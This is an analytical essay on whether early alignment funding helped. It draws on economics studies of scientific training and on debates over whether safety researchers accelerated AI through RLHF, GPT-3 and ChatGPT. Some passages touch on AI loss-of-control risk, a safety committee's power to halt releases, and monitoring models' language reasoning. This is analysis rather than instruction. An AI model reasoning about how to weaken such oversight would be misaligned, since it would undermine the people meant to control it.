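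## Studies of how training shapes scientists' later work

Early alignment posts were not assigned at random, so the effect of training on researchers' later work is hard to isolate. Researchers have studied how training affects scientists' skill and direction more carefully in larger sciences, where a grant cut-off, a purge of professors or a wave of migration created something closer to an experiment. They found that good training makes scientists more productive, but that changing subject takes time and lowers the impact of their work. For a theorist who turned to language models around 2020, these losses could have cancelled much of the gain in skill.

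### General and specific human capital

Economists use "human capital" to mean the knowledge and skills that make someone productive. In *Human Capital* (1964), Gary Becker distinguished general human capital, which is useful to many employers, from specific human capital, which is useful only to the firm that provided the training. Later economists applied this distinction to occupations and fields. For a researcher, knowing how to design an experiment is general, while knowing the standard proofs about ideal agents is specific.

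A simple formula shows what happens when a researcher changes subject:

**Productivity on the new subject = G + tS**

G is the researcher's general human capital, S is the capital specific to the old subject, and *t* is the share of S that carries over to the new subject, from 0 to 1. When OpenAI's researchers went from using human feedback on video games to using it on text, *t* was high because the same reward model and loss worked in both. For Leike's theorems about AIXI, *t* was close to zero.

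The skill effect is an increase in general capital (G). The direction effect comes partly from specific capital (S), since someone who has spent years learning a method has a reason to look for problems that suit it. That capital is useful if those problems matter later, but otherwise it gives the researcher a reason to keep working on the wrong problems. An early post can also change what someone thinks is worth studying, even if they learn no specialised technique.

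The human-capital defence can still hold if *t* is zero, but only if the early post raised G by more than the person's next-best option would have.

### Applicants on either side of a cut-off

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards fellowships to scientists who have recently finished their doctorates. In *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied all applications from 1980 to 2000, including unsuccessful ones. They estimated that a fellowship led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%.

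Their main method, regression discontinuity, relies on the fact that reviewers can't rank people very precisely. An applicant who just made the cut-off was probably no better than one who just missed it, so a jump in later output at that point is likely to come from the money. Officials sometimes depart from the ranking, which means the jump in output has to be divided by the jump in funding:

**Effect of a grant = (papers just above − papers just below) ÷ (share funded just above − share funded just below)**

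Suppose 90% of people just above the line get a fellowship, compared with 30% of those just below it. If everyone just above the line averages 5.4 papers and everyone just below averages 4.8, the effect of a fellowship is the 0.6-paper difference divided by the 0.6 difference in the share who get one, or one paper.

Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, studied the same NIH fellowship scheme and warned that regression discontinuity doesn't fit many science-funding programmes. If officials fund particular applicants below the cutoff because they seem promising, the funded and unfunded applicants near it are no longer alike. Jacob and Lefgren got about the same answer from an ordinary regression, which is mildly reassuring, though that regression could share some of the same bias.

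Ginther and Heggeness also found that peer review predicted good science and later independence better than officials' discretion did. If NIH reviewers can pick out people who will do well, the people who hired for FHI and CHAI may have been able to as well, which supports the selection explanation for the alumni's success.

The 20% is a useful rough figure for the effect of skill, but it probably includes other effects too. The five years include the fellowship itself, so some of the extra work may have come from having time for research. The paper count also doesn't measure whether the scientist was still more productive ten years later.

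The measured effect of funding also depends on what rejected applicants do instead. In the working-paper version of *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren suggest that NIH grants have limited effects partly because rejected applicants find money elsewhere. Other funding was easier to find in American biomedicine than in alignment before 2020, when a handful of funders supported most of the independent work. Someone MIRI turned down might have gone back to software. The NIH result could therefore badly understate how much an early alignment post affected whether someone entered the field, even if it is about right for the post's effect on their skill.

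The same economists found that standard NIH research grants, which mostly go to established scientists, were much poorer value. A grant worth about $1.7 million produced only one additional publication, according to the published version (2011). In the working paper, the increase was 7%. A postdoctoral fellowship had about the same effect and costs a small fraction as much. This favours supporting people early in their careers, as the funders of the early groups did.

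### Students whose professors were dismissed

Between 1933 and 1934, the Nazis dismissed about 18% of Germany's mathematics professors, according to Times Higher Education. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) uses the dismissals to measure how much doctoral students gain from good professors. This is normally hard to measure because the best students go to the best departments, but the dismissals suddenly lowered the quality of some departments for reasons unrelated to how promising their students were.

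He reported the effect of raising faculty quality by one standard deviation, which is roughly the step from an average department to one better than five in six:

| Outcome for the student | Effect |
|---|---|
| Publishes the dissertation in a top journal | 13 percentage points more likely |
| Becomes a full professor | 10 percentage points more likely |
| Has any citations over a lifetime | 16 percentage points more likely |
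| Number of lifetime citations | 6.3 more |

These effects are large and last much longer than the five years that Jacob and Lefgren studied. Students of highly cited professors suffered most from the dismissals. Some of them may have lost contacts rather than skill, since an eminent professor can also recommend a student for a job. Lost contacts are a weaker explanation for the citation results, though well-connected people tend to get cited more.

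*Peer Effects in Science*, another study of the dismissals, found that the quality of the local department strongly affected doctoral students but did not affect professors' productivity, which depended instead on the quality of their co-authors, wherever those co-authors worked. A post at an early group should therefore have done more for a student like Shah or Gleave than for an established professor such as Dragan.

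However, Waldinger measured the difference between a good department and a worse one. A student who turned down CHAI for another strong laboratory at Berkeley might have had equally good professors, and perhaps some of the same ones. If so, his results imply that the gain from choosing CHAI would be close to zero. The gain would be larger for the unconventional recruits Ngo remembers at DeepMind.

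MIRI is the hardest case to defend on this evidence. Open Philanthropy's advisers compared its output under review to the work of a bright graduate student without a supervisor, and Waldinger's study suggests that much of the value of training comes from a good supervisor. Young fields have few people with decades of experience to pass on, though some of the early groups could draw on experienced researchers from machine learning.

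### What advisers pass on

*Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching* (Liu, Stuart and Azoulay, 2017) examined whether mentors change what academic biomedical scientists choose to do, which the studies of productivity don't measure. It found that young scientists who trained under an adviser with patents became more likely to patent their own work.

A simple comparison could produce this result even if advisers had no influence, because scientists interested in business may look for advisers who share the interest. Suppose 80 of 100 business-minded scientists choose a patenting adviser, as do 20 of 100 others. Later, 40% of the business-minded group and 10% of the others file patents, whoever trained them. Of the 100 people with patenting advisers, 34 will file patents, more than double the 16 among the 100 without.

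Liu and his co-authors dealt with this partly by weighting people according to how likely they were to have the adviser they got:

**Weight = 1 ÷ probability of having that kind of adviser**

In the example, a business-minded scientist with a patenting adviser gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, and any other scientist with a patenting adviser gets 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5. After weighting, the two kinds of scientist count equally within each adviser group. The patenting rate is then 25% with either sort of adviser, so the false effect disappears. In the real data, an effect remained after weighting.

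Weighting can correct only for recorded differences, so the study also used an instrumental variable. This is something that affects whom a scientist trains with, and that can affect whether they patent only through that choice of trainer. Readers have to judge whether the instrument affects patenting in any other way, so the result is less secure than one from random assignment.

Scientists choose an adviser for a few reasons, such as the research topic, and are then exposed to habits that played no part in the choice. A claim that the adviser influenced them is more believable when it concerns one of those habits. This distinction is especially helpful for studying the early alignment groups. Someone who went to CHAI because she was worried about AI risk can't have got the worry there, but she may have picked up her supervisor's taste in experiments.

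Eesley and Wang's *Social Influence in Career Choice* has a stronger design, but its subject is further from scientific training. The study randomly assigned students in an entrepreneurship class to a mentor who either was or was not an entrepreneur. Those with an entrepreneur were more likely to go on to an entrepreneurial career, particularly if their parents were not entrepreneurs. The mentor also influenced whether students joined a young company.

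This is good evidence that direction effects exist, and it suggests that they are strongest in people who haven't already had the same influence at home. The early groups mostly attracted people who had been reading about AI risk for years, so mentors there probably changed their general aims less than they would have changed a newcomer's.

### The cost of leaving a subject

The collapse of the Soviet Union let economists study how scientists change subject under pressure. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians, roughly a tenth of the total, left after 1992, and around a third of them settled in the United States. They were strong in particular areas, such as differential equations, which made up almost 18% of Soviet papers but only about 5% of American ones. As a result, some American mathematicians suddenly faced many new rivals while others faced few.

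Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Cognitive Mobility*, used 711,497 papers by 78,684 American mathematicians to study how they responded to the arrival of Soviet mathematicians. Of 73 fields, they labeled the ten most common in Soviet mathematics "Soviet-style". Americans who had started in a Soviet-style field wrote 30 to 35% of their later papers outside those ten fields in the 1980s, and about half by 2005. After controlling for differences between individuals and years, the Soviets' arrival was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in that share.

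Immigration explains only part of the rise. Mathematicians elsewhere also moved away from Soviet-style fields, by about 9 points, though their countries took in some émigrés too. Borjas and Doran roughly estimate that the new arrivals account for 7.5 points of the American change.

Mathematicians were slow to move into new fields. Before 1992, the average gap between two Soviet-style papers by the same person was 0.8 years. When a mathematician who had started in a Soviet-style field first published in an American-style one, the gap was 2.3 years, and it grew to 5.1 years after the Soviets arrived. Comparing mathematicians with themselves at other points in their careers gives smaller estimates, with a first paper in a new area adding about 0.8 years to the gap before 1992 and 2.1 years afterwards.

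Borjas and Doran caution that their study can't show why mathematicians who changed topics took longer to publish their next paper. Learning a new topic may have delayed them, but they may also have changed topics because their work had already stalled.

The most productive mathematicians in Borjas and Doran's study were the least likely to leave their areas. The Soviet influx had no effect on the chance of entering a new area for those who published about 3.5 papers a year, a rate that only one in a hundred exceeded. The most productive also lost less time when they did move, so the difficulty of moving doesn't explain why they stayed. Borjas and Doran think they benefited from their new Soviet colleagues. By analogy, a talented theorist who still works on agent foundations may be working where she is most productive.

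*The pivot penalty in research* (Hill and colleagues, 2025) uses millions of papers and patents to study how scientists and inventors fare when they change direction. It measures how far a scientist has moved by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in that person's earlier papers. A theorist who had always cited logic journals and then cited only machine learning conferences would score close to the maximum. The further people moved, the less often their work was among the most cited in its field and year. This penalty appeared in nearly every field and has grown over the past five decades.

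Citations are a poor measure of what a safety funder wants. Researchers may also change subjects because they are already doing badly, but the citation penalty for changing also appeared after unexpected events pushed or pulled researchers into new subjects. This makes earlier difficulties a less likely explanation for the penalty.

### What this predicts for a theorist in 2020

For alignment, the shock was mostly on the side of demand. Borjas and Doran mention a similar case in economics, where many researchers had studied the unusual stability of the American economy before the crisis of 2008 made that topic much less attractive. Adapting their model, a theorist should move if:

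**Value of her work on the old subject < value of her work on the new subject − cost of moving**

Language models made the new subject more valuable to work on. A theorist could therefore be right to switch to it even if she would be less productive there, provided its problems were enough more important than her old ones. But her switch would not show that her years of theory were good preparation, since she might have done better with ordinary training in machine learning.

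To compare those two histories, let T be the number of years of work that a funder cares about after 2020, *r* the years lost to changing subject, and *k* the gain in general skill from the early post compared with ordinary training. The early post leaves her ahead if:

**(T − r) × (1 + k) > T, or k > r ÷ (T − r)**

The table uses the delays Borjas and Doran found in within-person comparisons of mathematicians. The last column assumes a 20% skill gain, taken from the NIH fellowships.

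| Years lost | Years that count | Skill gain needed to break even | Change in output if the skill gain is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 19% | +1% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 9% | +11% |
| 2.1 | 5 | 74% | −31% |
| 2.1 | 10 | 27% | −6% |

These figures are only a guide. They include the whole delay as lost work, although someone learning a new subject is rarely idle. They also leave out the pivot penalty, and including it would make the early post look worse. The 20% is generous here because it compares having a fellowship with not having one, while the theorist's alternative was another kind of good training.

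On this evidence, a theorist who moved to language models in 2020 would likely have published her first paper on them a year or two later than someone who already worked on them, and that paper would likely have attracted less notice. Her knowledge of her old subject would have helped little. She would probably have kept some of her mentors' habits and their sense of what was important. Over ten years, her output would be within about 10% of what it would have been with ordinary training.

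The answer depends on what she would otherwise have done. If she would have studied another kind of theory, she would have faced a similar delay, so the delay doesn't count against the early post. If she would have left research, the entry effect outweighs any delay.

Some famous alumni, such as Leike, moved faster than this, but we would expect the most able researchers to lose the least time, based on Borjas and Doran's results.

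A student who started in 2020 had no earlier subject to leave. In Borjas and Doran's data, newcomers adjusted without the setback of switching fields. The share of new American mathematicians whose first paper was in a Soviet-style field fell from 33% in 1989 to about 22% in 2007. A funder who had waited could have paid newcomers to start directly on language models, although fewer experienced people would then have been available to supervise them.

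### A subject that was new to everyone

The penalty for changing subject comes from competing with people who already know the new one. The most obvious reason to expect alignment to be different is that in 2020 nobody had spent ten years on the safety of large language models. A theorist who moved into the field then may have been less far behind than a topologist who takes up differential equations.

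The COVID-19 pandemic is a useful check because the disease was also new to everyone. Hill and colleagues found that researchers who came to it from distant subjects were still at a disadvantage. People who had worked on other viruses were better prepared for the new one, as were people who had trained earlier language models when a new kind appeared. Ryan Lowe's quick rise at OpenAI fits this pattern, since he had previously worked on generating text.

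A better reason for optimism is that language-model safety had very few researchers compared with mathematics. The longest delays in mathematics came after 1992, and Borjas and Doran think they may reflect many people trying to move into the same areas at once. The shorter delay of 0.8 years is therefore probably the better guide for language-model safety. Researchers in machine learning also usually post their papers online without waiting for a journal, which would shorten the delay further.

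The job markets also differed. Borjas and Doran note that tenure and a fairly fixed demand for academics limit what universities can gain from new arrivals. Many new mathematics PhDs couldn't find work around 1992. AI companies and safety organisations, however, were growing when the theorists changed subject, so a newcomer could get a post without displacing anyone.

A kind of specific capital that these studies barely measure may also be valuable in a young field. When a subject has no agreed list of problems, someone who has spent years thinking about what could go wrong may see sooner which experiments are worth running. Hubinger's move from an argument about learned goals to tests on language models fits this, since he pursued the same question with a new method. In the formula, *t* would be higher for questions than for techniques.

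If early alignment work gave its researchers a head start in choosing problems, that advantage should shrink as the questions become public. By the time MATS was training people in 2022, a newcomer could read the earlier papers in a few weeks and start from the same questions. Any head start should therefore appear mainly in what the early researchers published in the first two or three years after GPT-3.

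## Safety researchers who advanced AI capabilities

Several early safety researchers also helped to build the language models that started a race between AI companies. If faster progress made AI more dangerous, that work did harm, which could outweigh the benefit of their safety research. This possibility is a problem for the human-capital defence, in which every researcher trained for safety work counts as a gain.

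In *What just happened?* (August 2026), Richard Ngo makes the most detailed case that safety researchers advanced AI capabilities. He worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, so he saw some of the events himself, and he is very critical of his own part in them. His evidence that safety researchers sped up AI is strong. There is much less evidence that alignment philanthropy put them in a position to do so, and Ngo doesn't claim to know whether the result was bad.

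### Ngo's argument

In Ngo's account, the field planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities. From about 2016, researchers such as Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei moved towards experiments on existing kinds of machine learning. Ngo thinks events have borne out Christiano's view that such systems could lead to human-level AI. He argues that the plan went wrong because of how people justified their projects. A researcher who wants to work on an exciting model can usually imagine a worse world where someone less careful builds it. Colleagues seldom challenged these justifications because they were afraid to criticise powerful people.

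He calls the result "pessimization", meaning that people bring about the opposite of what they set out to do. This charge is mainly about judgement and honesty, and it could be true even if the acceleration turned out to be harmless, so it doesn't settle what funders got for their money.

Ngo also thinks that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. *Safetywashing*, a study of safety benchmarks, found that about half of the benchmarks it tested closely tracked models' general ability, according to a co-author's comment on *What just happened?*. This supports Ngo's view of the labels, but a benchmark can track general ability even if the research behind it didn't make any model more capable.

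### Scaling GPT-2 and GPT-3

Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever did most of the work on OpenAI's first GPT model, and Ngo does not present either of them as an alignment researcher. Amodei then pushed to build the larger GPT-2 and GPT-3, and led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips. He argued that alignment research needed stronger models.

Two books support this account of Amodei's reasons. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* quotes him as wanting to practise on systems that posed some of the same difficulties as human-level AI before facing human-level AI itself. In Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, Geoffrey Irving recalls that the team struggled to get language models to follow instructions and then decided, "let's just make the language models stronger".

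From what he has heard or concluded, Ngo understands that Amodei also wanted to extend OpenAI's lead over China, and that Christiano opposed the scaling inside the company. Mallaby's book, however, names Christiano alongside Amodei and Irving as favouring it, while Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2. Because these accounts conflict, it would be unfair to count Christiano among the people responsible for GPT-2's size.

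Ngo has withdrawn his accusation that Amodei was unwilling to hold back OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which drew outside researchers' attention to how far larger models might go. Commenters on *What just happened?* replied that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it at all. Ngo admitted that he had inferred Amodei's attitude from the fact that Amodei was the paper's senior author. His mistake, which he corrected promptly, shows that even a former employee can misread a colleague's motives.

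### WebGPT and ChatGPT

John Schulman had been at OpenAI from the beginning and co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper led by Amodei. By 2021 he was working on WebGPT, which let a GPT model browse the internet. Ngo remembers him describing it as an alignment project, on the grounds that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders, whom Ngo describes as motivated by alignment, joined the work.

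A commenter who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team at the time remembers the same argument, and remembers telling the people involved that it was a bad one. This supports Ngo's memory, but the commenter was replying to his essay and already knew his account.

The connection to ChatGPT is less certain. Ngo understands that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and an unnamed researcher described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". He doesn't clearly remember how the team justified the launch, but he guesses they thought someone else would do it if they didn't.

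### Gopher and Anthropic's first assistants

Irving's role in starting Gopher at DeepMind is better supported, because Mallaby also credits him with shifting the company towards language. His next project, Sparrow, changed minds too, including that of DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, who had expected reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to be too easy a trick to work. Hassabis later concluded, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Ngo believes that Sparrow mattered for Gemini, the company's later family of models.

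Ngo recalls people at DeepMind arguing that language models were a safer route to human-level AI than agents trained by reinforcement learning, though he can't remember who said it first. He doubts they were sincere, since alignment researchers at all three leading companies went on to add reinforcement learning to their language models. But someone could reasonably fear an agent that learns everything from rewards and worry less about a model that starts with human writing and then gets some reinforcement learning.

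The clearest written evidence comes from Anthropic, which Amodei and others founded after leaving OpenAI. In a passage that Ngo quotes, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, the company's first paper, says that the field once had an excuse for not tackling alignment directly, because no highly capable general-purpose AI was available to study. It adds that language models had removed that excuse. The researchers aimed to train an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless.

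Ngo objects that Anthropic's researchers had to create the assistant before they could align it, so the project built a predecessor of Claude, the company's commercial product, under the name of alignment research. The quoted passage supports his account of what the company did, but it can't show whether the researchers believed their own explanation, and Ngo says he doesn't know which of them did. A second paper, on training a helpful and harmless assistant with human feedback, closely resembled InstructGPT and Sparrow.

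He credits Anthropic for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT. A commenter on his essay says Amodei told an interviewer that the company held back to avoid speeding up the race, though the commenter would have preferred to hear this from someone with less at stake. This restraint supports having safety-minded people in charge, but it made little difference to the race because OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway.

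### How much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT

Christiano, Leike and their colleagues extended RLHF from video games to language models, so its role in ChatGPT is important to any account of what their early work led to. People outside alignment soon saw its commercial value. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a researcher's reaction to OpenAI's 2022 paper, recommended the work even to readers interested only in capabilities, because it made a model perform similarly to one about a hundred times larger.

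In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. According to *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, he described RLHF as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder problems, such as debate. He also warned against assuming that progress on RLHF is progress on alignment.

He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations instead. He also doubts that RLHF depended on alignment researchers. In the discussion below *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he points out that Schulman's team built ChatGPT and that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist, had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success. He concludes that Schulman would have tried RLHF or found something just as good.

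Oliver Habryka disagreed in the same discussion, arguing that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT, by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, advanced capabilities as much as roughly $10 billion of extra investment would have. He attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

Christiano answered that ChatGPT made such an impression because people had badly underestimated language models, and that something else, probably GPT-4, would soon have corrected them. He accepted that someone could reasonably call the launch destructive, but not that the whole $10 billion investment depended on it. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. If he is right, the launch made the investment happen a few months earlier.

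Ngo sides with Habryka. His main evidence is that InstructGPT beat the far larger GPT-3, but this doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of imitating good examples, and Christiano claims that imitation would have been enough. Beth Barnes also told Ngo that the result probably overstated InstructGPT's advantage, because OpenAI had trained the model to please the same labellers who judged the comparison. Ngo later conceded that accounting for this could shrink the difference considerably. He still finds it suspicious that Christiano defended RLHF without discussing a result from his own paper.

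OpenAI's 2020 experiments on summaries are more relevant because they compared RLHF directly with imitation, and RLHF performed better. But the imitation model was trained on summaries by ordinary Reddit users, and one trained on excellent examples might have done much better.

Ngo's other example is Sydney, the early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he says had no RLHF and behaved erratically. If so, this suggests that RLHF helped make chatbots pleasant to use. But Sydney also attracted enormous attention, which fits Christiano's view that language models would have astonished the public with or without RLHF. RLHF probably made ChatGPT a better product, but any estimate of how much later the investment would have come without it is still a guess.

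### Whether others would have built these systems

A serious defence of these researchers is that someone else would have done the same work soon afterwards. One of Ngo's commenters pointed out that Google, Facebook, Nvidia and many universities were all working on AI and didn't need encouragement from alignment researchers to continue. Another commenter estimated that the safety community brought AI forward by at most two to four years. Hao disagrees, arguing that only OpenAI could have started the race to build enormous models. Ngo thinks she gives too little weight to the steady growth of computing power.

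But Ngo has a good reply to individual researchers who say someone else would have done the work. That other person often cared about alignment too. Researchers motivated by alignment played a leading part in OpenAI's InstructGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Anthropic's assistants, which were similar projects. Each group could truthfully have said that stopping would change little as long as the others carried on.

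An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose three safety-minded teams would finish a chatbot in January, May and September of the same year, and the first team with no interest in safety would finish 30 months after the January team. The effect of stopping depends on who stops:

| Who stops | Delay before the first chatbot |
|---|---|
| The January team only | 4 months |
| The May team only | None |
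| The September team only | None |
| All three | 30 months |

If each team counts only the effect of its own decision, the three delays add up to four months, and 26 months of acceleration are attributed to no one. A researcher choosing a job may be right to consider only her own effect, but a philanthropist who supported the whole field has to consider the effect of the field's existence, which could be much larger.

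### Whether faster progress was bad

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, gave the most thorough reply in the comments on *What just happened?*. He said he would have made the same choices as Christiano and ought to change course if those choices had done harm, but he wasn't persuaded that they had.

Marks argues that alignment research will almost inevitably make AI more profitable, because many of the faults that annoy customers are alignment problems. The resulting acceleration of AI development therefore has to be weighed against what the research achieved. He thinks current models could cause much more havoc than they do, but mostly refrain. They also reason partly in ordinary language that people can monitor, and they are useful for work whose results no program can check. He thinks the decision to build AI from language models probably explains much of this.

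He also defends RLHF as a sensible first step towards debate. If researchers had started with debate and it had worked, they couldn't have told whether the arguments between the two systems had helped or whether human feedback alone would have done as well.

Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of that to luck. Another commenter told Marks that companies will fix faults that hurt their sales even without safety researchers' help, so the researchers gain little by fixing them early. The commenter argued that researchers would do more good by using the years before powerful AI to study problems that companies can't yet see.

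Part of the disagreement is about overhangs. An overhang is a stock of unused improvements, such as spare computing power, that could produce a sudden jump in AI capabilities once someone exploits it. Christiano has argued that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then rushed to catch up. Ngo finds this reasoning dangerously convenient, since it can justify speeding up almost anything.

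In a more careful version of the overhang argument, one commenter said that working faster now brings every level of capability forward, but AI also becomes dangerous when the world has fewer chips. Progress from that point would be slower, so researchers would have more months to study nearly dangerous models, which may be the most useful time to do research. Another commenter replied that AI will probably start to speed up its own development just as investment in chips is growing fastest, which would be close to the worst possible timing. Both arguments depend on events that haven't happened yet.

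Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's leading pessimists, praised OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries when it came out because the team had measured how its method broke down when they pushed it too far. Ngo said this praise also made him slightly more inclined to see RLHF as a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

### What safety researchers did from the inside

Safety-minded people at a leading company may also do good that outsiders couldn't. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff gave an example in the comments on *What just happened?*. When this person joined in 2018, the company advised researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as alarmism borrowed from science fiction. The company became less discouraging only after months of internal lobbying. The commenter says the arrival of Irving and Rohin Shah and earlier work by Leike and Victoria Krakovna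 helped.

This is one person's recollection, but all four people spent time in the early groups, and career records would never show this kind of benefit. Irving also helped start Gopher, so his career includes both the benefit and the harm.

Christiano is now making a larger bet on working from inside OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has appointed him to its board and its safety and security committee. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he estimates the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make that risk acceptable, but he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly.

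The committee appears to have real formal power. A commenter on his statement quoted OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, which lets the committee halt a model's release. Another commenter objected that most of the danger comes from training models and running them inside the company, which could happen before anyone proposes a release.

Ngo responded that ties to OpenAI had already led both him and Christiano to act with too little integrity. In the same discussion, Christiano confirmed publicly for the first time that he had signed the company's standard non-disparagement agreement when he left. Insiders can lose some freedom to speak in this way, and outsiders may then mistake their silence for approval, although the agreement doesn't show that Christiano would otherwise have criticised OpenAI.

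Some insiders also have doubts. Marks thinks that placing safety-minded people at companies to gain political leverage is a weak strategy, and he expects employees to lose influence as AI takes over more research. Explaining his move to the UK's AI institute, Irving wrote that the arguments for doing safety work at companies were often correct, but "uneasy to live in day to day".

### How much of this alignment funding caused

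Most of the people in Ngo's history did not owe their positions to alignment grants. Amodei was still new to the field when he led *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Schulman was a reinforcement learning specialist. Filan introduced Christiano in 2021 as an FHI associate who had gone to OpenAI after a doctorate in learning theory. Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017. Leike had spent about six months at FHI before DeepMind hired him.

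Open Philanthropy's grant paid some of OpenAI's costs from 2017, but the company's other backers could probably have kept these researchers there without it. Buck Shlegeris and Adam Gleave, who much more clearly had donor support, were not involved in the episodes Ngo describes. If only direct support counts, philanthropists bear little responsibility for the acceleration.

The same reasoning reduces what funders can claim as a success. A funder that counts Christiano, Irving and Leike among the returns on early alignment work has to count InstructGPT and Gopher too. A funder that instead blames the companies for this capabilities work, because they paid the salaries, should also credit them with what these researchers later did for safety.

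Donors may have contributed to capabilities less directly by making AI companies look responsible. Marks and Ngo discussed the possibility that these companies use the good reputation of safety research to recruit people for other work. A large grant from a funder worried about catastrophe could have lent OpenAI some of that reputation in 2017, though nobody has measured whether it did.

Funding may also have favoured people who worked close to the most powerful models. Jan Kulveit, whose research group in Prague studies how complex systems of agents behave, said in the comments on *What just happened?* that at a retreat in early 2023 the group thought of several ways to make language models more capable, but chose not to publish them. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though its funding has grown since the start of 2026. Withholding a dangerous idea produces no paper for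 funders to see, so a count of successful alumni will miss this kind of success.

#### Responsibility for a direction effect

RLHF was one of the strongest cases of an early project shaping what its researchers did next, and Christiano's account strengthens it. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he recalls trying the method on a small language model with Radford's help in mid-2017 and dropping the prototype because the results weren't good enough. He had hoped to finish a full version in the first half of 2018. He wrote this more than five years later, but the memory is specific and Radford could confirm it. If it is accurate, the plan to use human feedback on language is older than the published papers show.

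The evidence suggests that the Atari experiments led Christiano and Leike to use RLHF for language models. That makes the early project more responsible for what followed, good or bad, than if the experiments had only made them better programmers. A defender who credits the project with making today's models easier to control must therefore also hold it partly responsible for ChatGPT.

### How the sign of the return can change

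The return on early funding could be negative even if every funded person did useful safety work. A simple version of the calculation is:

**Net return = S − m × c**

Here *S* is the safety work that the funding produced, in person-years, and *m* is how many months earlier powerful AI arrives because of the funding. *c* is the harm to safety from each of those months, measured in person-years of safety work. If faster progress is good for safety, *c* is negative.

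One way to estimate *c* is to count the research that people no longer have time to do. If 600 people work on safety in the period before AI becomes dangerous, losing a month means losing 50 person-years of research (600 ÷ 12). The invented example of fifty funded people near the start gave a return of 32.5 person-years. Funding that brought dangerous AI forward by 0.65 months, or about 20 days, would cancel that return.

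The figures in the next table are also invented. They keep the safety work fixed at 32.5 person-years and change only the answers to the questions in dispute:

| Assumption | Months brought forward by funding | Cost per month | Net return, in person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others would have built the same systems just as soon | 0 | 50 | +32.5 |
| Safety researchers sped AI up by 6 months, and funding caused 5% of that | 0.3 | 50 | +17.5 |
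| They sped it up by 12 months, and funding caused 10% of that | 1.2 | 50 | −27.5 |
| As above, but having better models to study makes up for half the lost time | 1.2 | 25 | +2.5 |
| As above, but an early start slows later progress enough to be a net benefit | 1.2 | −10 | +44.5 |

Doubling the skill gain in the original example added only 7.5 person-years. The best and worst rows here differ by 72, so the effect on the pace of AI could easily matter more than anything people learned about research from the early posts.

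Both sides of the subtraction also have to use the same counterfactual. If Schulman would have developed RLHF just as soon, then *m* and the part of S that comes from having RLHF are both close to zero. One of Ngo's commenters compared the usual practice to accounting fraud, in which "the positive effects of your actions are considered counterfactual but the negative ones aren't". Critics can make the opposite mistake by blaming alignment researchers for ChatGPT while assuming that someone else would have made language models equally safe.
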